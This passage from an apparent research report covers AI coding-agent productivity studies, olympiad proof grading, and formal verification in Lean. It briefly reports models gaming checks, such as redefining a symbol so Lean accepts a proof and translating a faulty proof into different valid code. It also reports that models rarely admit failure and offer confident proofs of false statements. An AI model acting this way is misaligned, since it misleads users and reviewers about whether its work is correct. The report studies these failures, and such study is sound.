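For Claude 3.7 Sonnet (T = 78 minutes, f = 26 minutes, p = 0.38), delegation saves time only if instructing and reviewing together take less than about 20 minutes. If the pass rate were 80%, the limit would be about 42 minutes. The table shows how the limit on v changes with the pass rate and the repair time.

| Pass rate | 26 minutes to repair | 13 minutes to repair | No repair needed |
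|---|---|---|---|
| 38% | 20 minutes | 25 minutes | 30 minutes |
| 80% | 42 minutes | 52 minutes | 62 minutes |
| 100% | 52 minutes | 65 minutes | 78 minutes |

For a weak agent, the pass rate matters more than repairs. If an agent passes 38% of the time, a perfect pass rate would raise the limit from 20 to 52 minutes, while eliminating repairs would raise it only to 30. For an agent that passes 80% of the time, eliminating repairs would raise the limit to 62 minutes, compared with 52 for a perfect pass rate. Eliminating repairs becomes the larger gain once the pass rate p exceeds 1 − f/T, which is two-thirds here. If repair times have stayed near 26 minutes, unfinished work now loses users of the stronger models more time than outright failures do.

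Cutting the review time v by a minute saves a minute on every task, whatever the pass rate, while cutting the repair time by a minute helps only when the attempt passes.

The assumption that failed attempts are worthless is probably too pessimistic. If the programmer repairs every submission, whether or not it passed, the limit is T minus the average repair time, or 78 − 42 = 36 minutes, nearly twice the 20-minute limit.

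Other simplifications make delegation look better than it is. Agents tend to pass the easier tasks, which take less time by hand. If the tasks that Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed would have taken 50 minutes each by hand instead of 78, the limit would drop to about nine minutes. The limit is also calculated as if the programmer knew whether the attempt passed. In METR's study, the human author had written the tests as part of the task, but in ordinary use nobody has written them, so the reviewer has to work out whether the code is correct.

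### Defects that review misses

The model also leaves out faults found after merging. Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026), in *Who Finishes the Job?*, tracked such faults in popular GitHub projects in the first half of 2025. They looked for later bug fixes to the same files and used a language model to judge whether each fix repaired the earlier change. One of the researchers rechecked 60 of the fixes the language model had confirmed and found that it was right about 54.

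Within 30 days, 3.7% of merged agent pull requests needed a fix, compared with 2.3% of human ones. Within the same projects, the odds of a fix were 1.62 times as high for agents (95% interval 1.10 to 2.39).

The extra fixes add little time to the average task. If each took as long as the original task, the difference of 1.3 percentage points would add about one minute per merged submission. Missed defects would cancel the 52 minutes that a passing submission saves before review only if each took up about 65 hours on average. A serious security hole might well take up that much time, and the measured rates are lower bounds because they leave out slower fixes, fixes made in other files and faults that nobody has noticed.

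### The developer trial and its update

A randomised trial can measure the total effect on working time without estimating each part. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), 16 developers completed 246 tasks in projects they knew well. A simulated coin flip decided whether the developer could use AI tools on each task. The developers reported their working time, including time spent on changes after code review.

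Tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use AI. They had expected to take 24% less time, and afterwards still believed they had taken 20% less. On a 78-minute task, the slowdown is about 15 minutes. The break-even model would give the same result if instructing the AI and reviewing its work took 35 minutes. This is only an illustration, because the developers mostly worked alongside the AI rather than handing over whole tasks.

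Developers in the trial accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most reported making major changes to clean up its code. In the screen recordings that Becker and colleagues labelled, developers spent 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up AI output, which is too little to explain the slowdown on its own. They spent about as long on changes after code review with AI as without it, so they seem to have done most of the finishing before anyone else saw the code.

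The first trial is now mainly of historical interest because its developers mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. METR (2026) started a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten developers who returned from the first trial took 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more), and the 47 new developers took 4% less (interval from 15% less to 9% more).

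METR considers these results unreliable and thinks the true speed-up is probably larger. Some developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants held back tasks for the same reason. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and developers who ran several agents at once found it hard to say how long each task took. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarises the new data as suggesting "material acceleration", but that is stronger than the intervals support, since both include no effect.

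The change from a slowdown to a probable speed-up could mean that passing answers now take less work to finish, but it could also come from a higher pass rate or quicker review. Some participants also told METR that their code quality, or the amount of tests and documentation they wrote, differed between the two conditions, so part of any time saved may come from leaving work unfinished.

### Who does the reviewing

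The break-even model assumes one person does all the human work, but in a company, one programmer may save time by delegating while colleagues spend more time reviewing. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a software company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that engineers should double their merged pull requests within a year. The study uses records of 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

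By April 2026, output per developer had roughly doubled and total pull requests had grown 3.1-fold. The number of reviewers had grown only 1.5-fold, so there were about twice as many pull requests per reviewer. People reviewed more pull requests in total, but the company coped mainly by shifting review to automated tools. The share of pull requests with any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share in which a reviewer wrote a comment fell from about 39% to 21%. The share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%.

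He and colleagues also compared pull requests that the company had labelled as AI-authored with others by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size. After the announcement, the AI-authored ones received about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer from first human review to merging. The number of review rounds was about the same, so the delay does not seem to come from repeated repairs. Most of it may be waiting time, which does not take up anyone's working hours. The extra comments are better evidence that AI-authored pull requests take more work to review, though the increase is small.

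The company's code did not visibly get worse, and reverted changes did not become more common. In the week after an AI-authored pull request, developers were 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix, but they were also 4.8 points more likely to open a new feature, so they were mostly busier overall. This doesn't contradict the higher fix rate that Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found, because the comparison is too imprecise to reliably detect a difference of 1.3 points.

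It is unclear how far automated review can replace human review. The company's merge rate fell slightly, from 91% to 85%. By contrast, *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (2026) found that GitHub projects merged 45% of agent pull requests with only automated reviews and 68% of those with only human reviews. The study attributes the difference to noisy automated comments, but projects may also use automated review alone for the pull requests they care least about.

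### More code than releases

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 GitHub developers from writing code to releasing it in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*. They estimate that autocomplete tools raised coding activity by 40%. Adding agents that work alongside the developer brought the increase to 140%, and adding autonomous agents brought it to 180%. But Eastwood reports in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* that projects rose by only 50% and releases by 30%. More new apps appeared in app stores, but downloads did not rise to match.

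Comparing 180% with 30% is a little misleading. Demirer and colleagues did not estimate an effect on releases for autonomous agents, which can't release software themselves, so the 30% should presumably be compared with the 140%. The drop from 140% to 30% is still large.

They explain it by human bottlenecks, and estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort. An elasticity this low means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. In the standard production function with this elasticity, if AI and human effort start with equal weight, output is

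Y = (½A⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3),

where A and H are the amounts of AI and human effort relative to their starting levels. If human effort stays at 1, even unlimited AI effort raises output by only 26%. The equal weights are an assumption made here for illustration, but they show how a large increase in code could produce a small increase in releases.

None of this measures how much work it takes to finish an answer that already passes. The figures are consistent with the time people save going into testing and repairing code, but developers could also be putting more changes into each release or starting projects they never meant to publish. Downloads are even weaker evidence, because they depend on whether anyone wants the app.

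### Letting the agent revise

Instead of repairing a submission, a reviewer can send it back with comments. METR notes that many of the failings in its August study might be easy to fix this way, for instance by telling the agent that it forgot the documentation. Suppose each round costs the reviewer r minutes and has a probability q of settling every objection. The expected cost is r/q, which is less than the cost of repairing the code by hand when

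q > r/f.

If a round takes ten minutes and a repair takes 26, the agent's chance of settling everything in a given round, q, has to be at least 38%. This assumes q stays the same from round to round, though the objections left after several rounds are probably the hardest.

Studies of GitHub give some idea of how often revision happens, though they do not measure q. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) inspected 364 merged agent pull requests. Of these, 79% had no visible feedback loop and no code added by a reviewer. In 7.7% the merge followed a feedback loop, and in another 7.7% a reviewer had added commits (saved sets of changes). The rest were unclear. So when people visibly stepped in, they did some of the finishing themselves about half the time. Because the sample contains only merged work, it can't show how often submissions went unmerged despite feedback.

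The need for help varied widely between agents. People had stepped in on 29 of 49 merged pull requests from Copilot but only one of 167 from Codex. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues point out that Codex's commits appear under the developer's own name, so it may look more independent than it is. They left Codex out when they counted commits in 3,940 merged pull requests from the other four agents. The median pull request had three commits, and in 54% of the pull requests the agent had written every commit. The remaining 46% overstates human help, because it includes pull requests where an agent had not marked its commits as its own.

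Pull requests with more commits are more likely to need a fix after merging. Among merges in the same project that changed a similar number of files, ten times as many commits went with 6.1 times the odds of a later fix. Harder tasks may explain both the extra commits and the later faults.

More discussion does not reliably lead to acceptance. *How AI Coding Agents Communicate* (2026) found that, of five agents, Copilot's pull requests drew the most comments and had the lowest merge rate. Individual discussions are usually short. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) reports that human reviewers needed an average of 1.76 rounds of exchange for human-written code and about two rounds (11.8% more) for AI-generated code. A pull request can contain several such discussions, so these figures are not the number of revisions before acceptance.

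No study seems to have measured how much computation an accepted pull request takes, including revisions. The nearest figure comes from the company that He and colleagues studied. In April 2026 it spent $856 per developer on Claude Code, and the average developer opened about 44 pull requests, which works out at roughly $19 each. The figure for July 2025 was under $2, but part of the increase came from developers switching from Cursor, whose costs are not included.

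METR paid its developers $50 to $150 an hour, so $19 of computation costs as much as 8 to 23 minutes of a programmer's time. At $50 an hour, that would be about half of the 42 minutes that the break-even model allows for instructing and reviewing an agent with an 80% pass rate.

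## From correct final answers to correct proofs

Maintainers reject working code for many reasons, including taste. Mathematics allows a narrower comparison, because olympiad markers mainly check whether the argument proves the claim. In spring 2025, leading models did about as well as top human competitors on problems graded only by the final answer, but most earned less than 5% of the marks when they had to write proofs for a national olympiad. A year later, the best model earned 98% of the marks for its proofs.

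### Matching answers and marking proofs

Many of the results come from MathArena, a platform on which researchers at ETH Zurich and the Bulgarian institute INSAIT test models on recent competitions. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) describes how they grade problems with short answers. The model puts its answer in a box, and a program built on the algebra library SymPy checks whether it equals the stored answer. If the program can't read the answer, it prompts the model to rewrite it. A model judge also compares the two answers, and a person reviews every case where the judge and the program disagree (fewer than 1% of answers).

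Marking a proof takes much more work. The USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO) and the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) both have six problems worth seven points each, for a maximum of 42. In *Proof or Bluff?*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) tested models on the 2025 USAMO. They wrote their own marking scheme for each problem because the organisers don't publish one. Two judges marked every solution independently and gave partial credit for significant progress. All the judges had been in their national IMO team or reached the final stage of selection for it.

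Problem 5 of that olympiad shows how a right answer can rest on an invalid argument. It asks for all positive integers k such that

(1/(n+1)) · [C(n,0)ᵏ + C(n,1)ᵏ + … + C(n,n)ᵏ]

is an integer for every positive integer n, where C(n,i) is the number of ways to choose i things from n. The answer is every even k. Ruling out odd k takes one line: for n = 2 the expression is (2 + 2ᵏ)/3, which is an integer only if k is even. The hard part is to show that every even k works for every n.

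Suppose a model computes the expression for k = 2 and k = 4 with n from 1 to 4, gets an integer all eight times, and concludes that every even k works. An answer matcher would accept this because the conclusion is true. A marker would presumably give some credit for ruling out odd k and little else, since eight cases prove nothing about the others. A few cases can mislead, because odd values of k also give integers at n = 1 and n = 3 but fail at n = 2.

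Petrov and colleagues often saw models generalise from small cases in this way. Doing so is reasonable when only the answer counts, which may be why models trained on final answers do it. Petrov and colleagues also saw the reverse on the same problem, when the model QwQ worked out that all even k satisfy the condition but put only the number 2 in its answer box. They attribute this to training that bases its reward on a boxed answer.

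### The same problems scored both ways

Measuring the gap properly requires both scores on the same problems. *The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025) provided the cleanest early comparison. The whole corpus contains 5,062 proofs of 1,010 problems, written by six models and labelled correct or incorrect by 13 expert judges. For the comparison, the researchers took 112 problems from four answer-only competitions held in 2025 and asked the models for a full proof as well as the answer. They kept only attempts with the right final answer, resampling where necessary, and gave those proofs to the judges.

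This design directly measures P(H|C), the share of passing outputs that the judges accepted. Multiplying that share by the share of right answers gives the acceptance rate for all outputs, because false fails are rare in mathematics. However, the judges' rules allowed a small slip in calculation.

When a correct final answer also needed a valid proof, Gemini 2.5 Pro's score fell by only 8%, while o3's fell by almost 30%, to 59.5%. If these are percentage points, o3 answered a little under 90% of problems correctly, and about two-thirds of those answers came with a valid proof. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered a similar share correctly, so the two models would have scored about the same on final answers alone, but about nine in ten of Gemini's correct answers must have come with a valid proof.

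Some of o3's loss may come from terse writing. The judges counted a proof as correct if it would earn at least five of the seven points, but they rejected proofs that left out long algebra or called a step trivial when it wasn't obvious. The models were told not to skip steps, so the judges assumed, probably too harshly in some cases, that a model that skipped a step couldn't supply it.

Errors by the judges can't explain a loss as large as o3's. Two judges read about a tenth of the corpus and agreed on 90.4% of those proofs. If their errors are independent and each judge is wrong with probability p, then (1 − p)² + p² = 0.904, which gives p ≈ 5%. Most disagreements arose because one judge overlooked a mistake, so the labels are more likely to be too lenient than too strict.

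Harder problems had a larger share of invalid proofs, and geometry had the largest share of the four main subjects. All the problems came from answer-only competitions. They were fairly easy for most of the models, but Olympiad problems are considerably harder.

### Olympiad results from 2025 to 2026

Petrov and colleagues gave 11 models four attempts at each problem of the 2025 USAMO. Seven of the models averaged 2.0 points or less out of 42. One of their 168 solutions earned full marks. The other four models averaged between 8.0 and 12.6 points, mostly from the two easiest problems.

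Sources differ on how good the best model was at the time of the competition. *Beyond Benchmarks* gives the best earlier model a score just below 5%, whereas Petrov and colleagues count Gemini 2.5 Pro, which scored about 25%, as available before the problems became public. Google released it within about a week of the competition, so the disagreement is over a few days. Scores have since risen a long way from either figure.

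| Competition | System | Score | Who marked it |
|---|---|---|---|
| USAMO, March 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 (first version), Grok 3 | 2.0 of 42 (5%) | Judges recruited by researchers |
| USAMO, March 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025 version) | 12.6 of 42 (30%) | Judges recruited by researchers |
| IMO, July 2025 | Experimental OpenAI model | 35 of 42 (83%) | Graders chosen by OpenAI |
| Putnam, December 2025 | DeepSeek-v3.2-Speciale in a proof-search program | 86% | Official graders |
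| USAMO, March 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 98% | Three model judges, then human review |
| IMO, July 2026 | NVIDIA's Nemotron system | 30 of 42 (71%) | Official graders |
| IMO, July 2026 | Huawei's Celia, Xiaohongshu's dots-note-3.0 | 42 of 42 (100%) | Official graders, according to reports |

The scores aren't directly comparable, because the problems, the systems and the marking all changed. OpenAI's result is open to some doubt because the company chose its own graders, although Google DeepMind also reached 35 points that year. The official results are harder to dispute. In the Putnam, an American competition for undergraduates, the organisers used the same rubrics and graders for the models' solutions as for the students'. The graders knew that AI systems had written the solutions, but not which system had written each one. A score of 86% would have placed the system among the top three human entrants.

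*An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge et al., 2026) describes NVIDIA's entry to the 2026 IMO. The system scored 30 points, one above the gold medal threshold, with full marks on four problems and one point on each of the other two. The models that checked its proofs during the contest had estimated about 32 points, because they gave too much credit to the two failed proofs. A separate jury of models that graded the proofs afterwards also gave those two too much credit.

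Two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu, announced perfect scores at the same olympiad. Only seven of the 666 human competitors achieved one, according to HotNews.ro's *Premieră* (2026), relaying Agence France-Presse. An investor, Deedy Das, also reported 42 points for four other systems, including models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Jurnalul.ro's *Premieră mondială* (2026) notes that Claude-based agents, not the organisers, marked those solutions. NVIDIA's model graders overrated two proofs at the same olympiad, so Das's figures are much weaker evidence than the official ones.

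### Final answers and proofs in 2026

MathArena tests current models on both final-answer and proof problems. The table shows its results from May 2026. The proof scores come from the 2026 USAMO and are shares of the available points, averaged over four attempts.

| Model | Final-answer competitions | USAMO 2026 proofs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 92.3% | 98.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.8% | 74.4% |
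| GPT-5.4 | 82.3% | 95.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.3% | 47.0% |
| DeepSeek-v4-Pro | 76.1% | 60.7% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 72.5% | 51.2% |
| Step 3.5 Flash | 66.1% | 44.6% |

The two columns cover different sets of problems, so subtracting one from the other does not measure the gap. The result would be about −6 points for GPT-5.5 and about −13 for GPT-5.4. A negative gap could hardly occur on a single set of problems, because a valid proof normally ends in the right answer.

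The negative numbers arise because the final-answer problems include some that MathArena chose for their difficulty. GPT-5.5 scored 97% on each of two ordinary competitions, the American Invitational Mathematics Examination and the Harvard-MIT tournament. It scored 80% on Apex, a set of 12 problems that four leading models of 2025 had failed on every attempt, and 94% on a larger companion set. These four scores average about 92%. The scoring also differs, since a final answer is either right or wrong while an unfinished proof can earn partial credit.

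For GPT-5.5, however, the proof score alone is enough to limit the gap. Its 98.2% means it lost three of 168 points across 24 solutions. Under the Open Proof Corpus standard, a solution needs five points out of seven to pass, so it must lose at least three to fail. At most one solution could have failed, so experts would accept at least 23 of the 24, or 96%. Even if an answer matcher passed all 24, the gap on these problems would be only about four points. A year earlier, o3 had a gap of almost 30 points on easier problems.

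The 98.2% is based on only six problems. Three model judges marked the solutions first, and people then reviewed each one with the judges' explanations available. On the two geometry problems, where solutions ran to pages of algebra, the reviewers assumed that the model judges had found every fault and mainly checked that the marks were consistent. An error that all three judges missed would probably have gone uncorrected. OpenAI also released GPT-5.5 the month after the olympiad, so its training data could have included published solutions, though GPT-5.4's 95.2% makes it unlikely that this explains much of the score.

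The weaker models still show a large difference between final answers and proofs. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 are four points apart on final answers and 48 points apart on proofs. Both models took the same two sets of problems, so the difficulty of the sets can't explain why the gap between the models is so much larger on proofs.

This comparison is imprecise because it uses so few problems. If the 24 solutions were independent, Claude Opus 4.6's score would have a margin of error of about 20 points. The true margin is wider because the four attempts at a problem tend to succeed or fail together. MathArena's researchers use these competitions to track the field as a whole and warn against ranking models by them. A difference of 48 points is probably real, but the order of Claude Opus 4.6, Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek-v4-Pro could easily be due to chance.

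### Did more computation close the gap?

As with any trend across model generations, we can't tell from the progress since 2025 whether more computation produced it. Models that cost more to run also don't reliably write better proofs. On the 2025 USAMO, o1-pro cost $228 to run and averaged 1.2 points, while the May version of DeepSeek-R1 cost 91 cents and averaged 12.6. In MathArena's 2026 tests, Claude Opus 4.6 cost an average of $3.16 per problem and GPT-5.5 cost $1.26. Prices are only a rough guide to computation, since they also depend on each company's profit margin and the efficiency of its hardware.

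Scores also depend on the program around the model. *AutoFyn Technical Report* (2026) compares models on the 2026 IMO in different *harnesses*, the programs that prompt a model and organise its work. GLM 5.2 averaged 20.7 points in its provider's own coding agent and 32.0 in AutoFyn's harness, enough to move it up a medal band. GPT-5.6 Sol gained only 2.0 points, and Claude Fable 5 solved all six problems in both. AutoFyn's developers were testing their own product, although three past IMO medallists reviewed the model-written audits of the proofs. A harness can also change how much computation a model uses, so this comparison doesn't separate the effect of the harness from the effect of computation.

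Moshkov and colleagues come closer, because they left NVIDIA's system running unchanged after the contest deadline. Within 76 minutes, the system had produced the four proofs that later earned full marks. Within 100 minutes, it had produced the proofs submitted for the other two problems, and it found nothing better before the deadline at four and a half hours. After almost eight and a half hours, it produced a new solution to Problem 6. Independent mathematicians unofficially gave this solution four points, compared with one for the submitted version.

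The contest run used about 2.31 billion tokens (the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes), although the system had found all six submitted proofs within the first 707 million. The new solution took a further 610 million tokens, about a quarter more, and raised the score on one problem by three points. The score on Problem 3 did not improve. None of the weaker models in AutoFyn's test solved that problem either, in 18 runs. For a given model, some problems seem to remain unsolved for much longer than others.

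### Asking for proofs of false statements

Olympiad competitors know that every problem has a solution, but researchers often try to prove statements that turn out to be false. A model is useful to them only if it doesn't produce convincing proofs of such statements. The models of 2025 rarely reported that they had failed. In the Open Proof Corpus, Dekoninck and colleagues looked at more than 1,700 incorrect solutions and found only 114 in which the output said that the model could not solve the problem. Of these, 109 came from o3.

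MathArena's BrokenArXiv benchmark tests whether models offer proofs of false statements. Its researchers take a result from the abstract of a recent mathematics paper and have a model alter it so that it contradicts the original but still looks plausible, for instance by reversing an implication. People then check that the altered version is believable. The tested model is simply told to try to prove the statement. It scores nothing for offering a proof, full marks for pointing out that the statement is false or admitting that it can't find a proof, and usually half marks for changing the statement without saying so and proving the new version.

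GPT-5.5 scored 71.7% and GPT-5.4 scored 37.7%. The next best models in the published comparison were Gemini 3.1 Pro with 16.2%, DeepSeek-v4-Pro with 14.2% and Kimi K2.6 with 13.7%. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 4.5%, less than the much cheaper Step 3.5 Flash, which scored 9.2%. A model judge assigned these scores, but its task was fairly easy. The statements are false, so any claimed proof must be wrong, and the judge only has to check whether the model claims one.

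GPT-5.4 earned 95.2% of the marks on the USAMO but scored well under half on BrokenArXiv, so a model can evidently be good at proving true statements without reliably rejecting false ones.

How much this matters depends on how often users ask about false statements. Let t be the share of statements that are true. Suppose a model claims a proof of every true statement, and that a share a of those proofs are valid. If it also claims a proof for a share b of the false statements, then the share of its claimed proofs that are valid is

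t·a / (t + (1 − t)·b).

Suppose a is 90% and b is roughly 100% minus the BrokenArXiv score, which makes b 28% for GPT-5.5 and 84% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. If one statement in ten is false, 87% of GPT-5.5's claimed proofs and 82% of Gemini's would be valid. If half of the statements are false, the figures fall to 70% and 49%. These figures are only illustrative, because the two models would also differ in a. They suggest that a model with a low BrokenArXiv score may be fine for a student working through a textbook but much less safe for someone testing new conjectures.

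A model with a low score may still be able to recognise a false statement. In a variant with 56 statements, the researchers showed each model the true and false versions separately and asked whether each was true. Gemini 3.1 Pro correctly rejected 60.7% of the false versions, although it had scored only 13.8% on them when asked to prove them. The instruction to prove something seems to account for much of the failure but not all of it, since guessing would have been right half the time and the model did better on the true versions, at 81.3%.

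Some models scored higher when allowed to criticise and revise their proofs up to twice. Gemini 3.1 Pro's score rose from 13.8% to 34.8% and Step 3.5 Flash's from 7.1% to 27.8%, while GLM 5.1's barely changed. In most of the remaining failures, the model found a fault in its proof and tried to repair it instead of questioning whether the statement was true.

The MathArena researchers concede that BrokenArXiv measures only how models respond when asked to prove a false claim, not how often they make errors in research generally. The instruction is also rather leading, and a careful mathematician would ask whether the statement is true before trying to prove it. But people who don't know the field well will ask for proofs this way, and they are the least able to spot a bad proof.

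### Proofs that a program can check

One protection against false proofs is to require them in Lean, a formal language in which a program can check every step. But models are much worse at writing proofs in Lean than in ordinary language. On 114 Putnam problems, Dekoninck and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro proved almost 83% in ordinary language, while the best formal model they tested, Goedel-Prover-V2, proved fewer than 19% in Lean. Judging these systems by a formal check would therefore have made them look far less capable than experts found them.

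The same was true of research mathematics in May 2026. GPT-5.5 gave the right final answer to 74.1% of MathArena's questions from recent papers, but in Lean it proved only 17.1% of a separate set of 41 statements. The problems differ, so the difference between these figures doesn't measure the gap either. The formal task is also unusually demanding, because some of the proofs could take thousands of lines and use mathematics that nobody has yet written in Lean.

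Formal checking also needs safeguards. A model can redefine a familiar symbol so that the statement becomes easier to prove, and Lean will accept the proof. MathArena runs a second program to catch this. It also has people check that each formal statement means the same as the original, because Lean would accept a valid proof of a mistranslated theorem.

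## What correct proofs can still lack

A correct proof establishes that a theorem is true, but mathematicians usually also want to learn why the result holds and to borrow methods for other problems. A proof that nobody can follow is therefore of limited use to them, even if every step is valid. Olympiad marks mostly measure correctness, and a check in Lean measures only correctness.

### What a Lean check covers

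When Lean accepts a proof, the formal statement follows from Lean's rules, provided that the code adds no axioms and doesn't use `sorry`, a keyword that marks a gap in the proof. Readers then have to check only the formal statement and the definitions behind it, not the steps. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026) describes a release in which readers would have 12 formal statements to read instead of 249 pages.

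In spring 2026, models could rarely produce Lean proofs for research mathematics. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 tied for the best score on MathArena's Lean problems, at 17.1%. According to *Beyond Benchmarks*, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 14.6% and Step 3.5 Flash scored zero, even though the models could run Lean code, search Lean's libraries and store lemmas for reuse.

A Lean check also doesn't show that a proof written in ordinary language is correct, even if a model produced the Lean code by translating that proof. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, for example, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to translate a faulty proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x ≥ −1. The written proof factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)². This is wrong, because at x = 0 the product is −1 and the expression is 1. The model's Lean code used the correct factorisation, (x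 − 1)²(x + 1), in which neither factor is negative when x ≥ −1. Lean accepted the code, but the written proof was still wrong.

Bastounis and colleagues found subtler mismatches between the paper and the Lean code for OpenAI's proof, announced in September 2026, that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can break down in finite time. One lemma in the paper bounds the first m derivatives of a function using m + 4 derivatives of the input. The closest theorem in the Lean code is weaker because it uses m + 5. The two arguments also rely on different infinite sums over a two-dimensional grid. The terms shrink with the cube of the distance from the centre in the paper and with the fourth power in the Lean code. Both sums converge because the number of grid points at a given distance grows in proportion to that distance.

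So both versions may be correct, and Bastounis and colleagues don't claim that the written proof is wrong. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, and that OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. The theorem is therefore probably true. But the Lean check gives mathematicians no assurance about the written proof, so they still have to referee it in the usual way.

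Bastounis and colleagues also argue that no algorithm can faithfully translate every mathematical text, because resolving the ambiguities of ordinary language is in general harder than deciding whether a program will ever stop. This is a worst-case result, so it is little guide to how often translations of actual papers go wrong.

### Five measures of style

Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Proofs Are Equal*, try to measure some of what a correctness check leaves out. Their benchmark, ProofRank, first appeared in May 2026, and the revised version covers 13 leading models. It consists of 382 competition problems with known final answers, for which the models have to write full proofs. It has five measures:

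- *Conciseness* is how little of the text one could remove without changing the argument.
- *Computational ease* is how far a proof avoids long calculations and case-by-case checking.
- *Cognitive simplicity* is how easy the techniques and the argument are to follow.
- *Diversity* is how much a model varies its approach over four attempts at a problem.
- *Adaptivity* is how often a model can write a correct proof using a technique that the user has asked for.

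To measure conciseness, a language model shortens each proof p as much as it can while keeping the logic intact. The *compressibility ratio* is then

C(p) = |p| / |shortened p|,

where the bars mean the number of English words. A 600-word proof that shrinks to 200 words has a ratio of 3. A 900-word proof that shrinks to 600 has a ratio of 1.5, so it counts as more concise although it is longer. This makes allowance for approaches that need a long proof. If two ratios differ by no more than 10% of the larger one, ProofRank treats the proofs as equally concise.

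ProofRank compares two models only on problems that both solved. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, first checks that the final answer is right and the argument is complete. Limiting the comparison to correct proofs matters because wrong proofs often look simpler, so someone who chose by readability alone would often pick a wrong one. When Petrov and colleagues dropped this limit, Step 3.5 Flash gained between 142 and 326 rating points on each of the four measures they recalculated, while the most accurate models mostly lost points.

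The ratings come from head-to-head comparisons. A model rated d points above another should win a comparison with probability 1/(1 + e^(−d/400)), which is 73% for a difference of 400 points. The table shows seven of the 13 models. It gives the average ratio for conciseness and the success rate for adaptivity, instead of ratings.

| Model | Accuracy | Average C(p) | Computational ease | Cognitive simplicity | Adaptivity |
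|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 93.4% | 1.46 | 1609 | 1256 | 90.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.3% | 1.93 | 1566 | 1338 | 77.7% |
| DeepSeek-v4-Pro | 72.0% | 1.43 | 1636 | 1306 | 75.2% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 71.2% | 2.90 | 852 | 1096 | 58.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 60.7% | 3.51 | 1027 | 1169 | 52.1% |
| GLM-5 | 49.1% | 2.78 | 829 | 1182 | 39.6% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 29.3% | 2.64 | 1414 | 1215 | 22.9% |

About 70% of the words in Gemini 3.1 Pro's proofs could be cut, compared with about 30% in DeepSeek-v4-Pro's. Petrov and colleagues found that the Gemini models often restate the goal, explain each step at length and then repeat the result before giving the final answer.

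### Do more accurate models write better proofs?

On every measure except diversity, the top rating goes to one of the three most accurate models. But these models don't always fill the top three places. GPT-5.4, for example, ranks first on cognitive simplicity but seventh on conciseness. Across all 13 models, the rank correlation between accuracy and the quality measures is only 0.2 to 0.4, apart from adaptivity at 0.89. (A rank correlation is 1 if two orderings agree completely and 0 if they are unrelated.) The high correlation for adaptivity is expected, since an attempt counts only if the proof is correct.

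The other correlations are low partly because, among the ten less accurate models, the more accurate ones tended to write more laborious proofs. In the published ratings for these ten, accuracy has a correlation of about −0.3 with conciseness and −0.6 with both computational ease and cognitive simplicity. This is weak evidence, because ten models is a small sample and leaving out the top three after seeing the results exaggerates the effect. Even with all 13, a measured correlation of 0.3 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.3 to 0.7.

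Comparisons between older and newer models from the same company are also mixed. The average compressibility ratio fell from 2.39 to 1.43 between DeepSeek-v3.2 and DeepSeek-v4-Pro, and from 1.93 to 1.46 between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Between Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.7 Flash it rose from 2.39 to 2.90, while accuracy more than doubled. GPT-5.6 Sol also has a lower rating for cognitive simplicity than GPT-5.4. It seems that developers can make proofs both more accurate and more concise, but that improving accuracy doesn't necessarily improve conciseness.

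### The price of asking for brevity

Petrov and colleagues tested a mild and a strong instruction to write shorter proofs on 11 of the models. Both made the proofs shorter, but the median model lost 5.5 points of accuracy with the mild instruction and 10.9 with the strong one. A proof had to be complete to count as correct, and the models often saved words by skipping difficult steps or asserting them without proof.

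The drop in score varied widely between models. With the strong instruction, GPT-5.6 Sol lost 31.7 points, which would take it from 93% to about 62%. Its proofs were already among the most concise, so it presumably had little padding left to cut. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had plenty of padding, lost 6.8 points with the strong instruction and none with the mild one. DeepSeek-v3.2 lost between 11 and 18 points under every style instruction, including opposite ones, so brevity can't explain all of its losses.

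Other requests usually lowered accuracy less. Asking for easier arguments lowered the median model's accuracy by 1.8 points and asking for lighter calculations lowered it by 2.3, but with 382 problems, these drops could be due to chance. Asking for several distinct methods in one answer lowered accuracy by 11 points.

It may take less effort to have a model write the full proof first and shorten it afterwards. The model that produced the shortened versions for the compressibility ratio did this, and a language model judged 94.1% of its versions equivalent to the originals. That judge may have missed some gaps that a mathematician would notice.

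### How well the measures match human judgement

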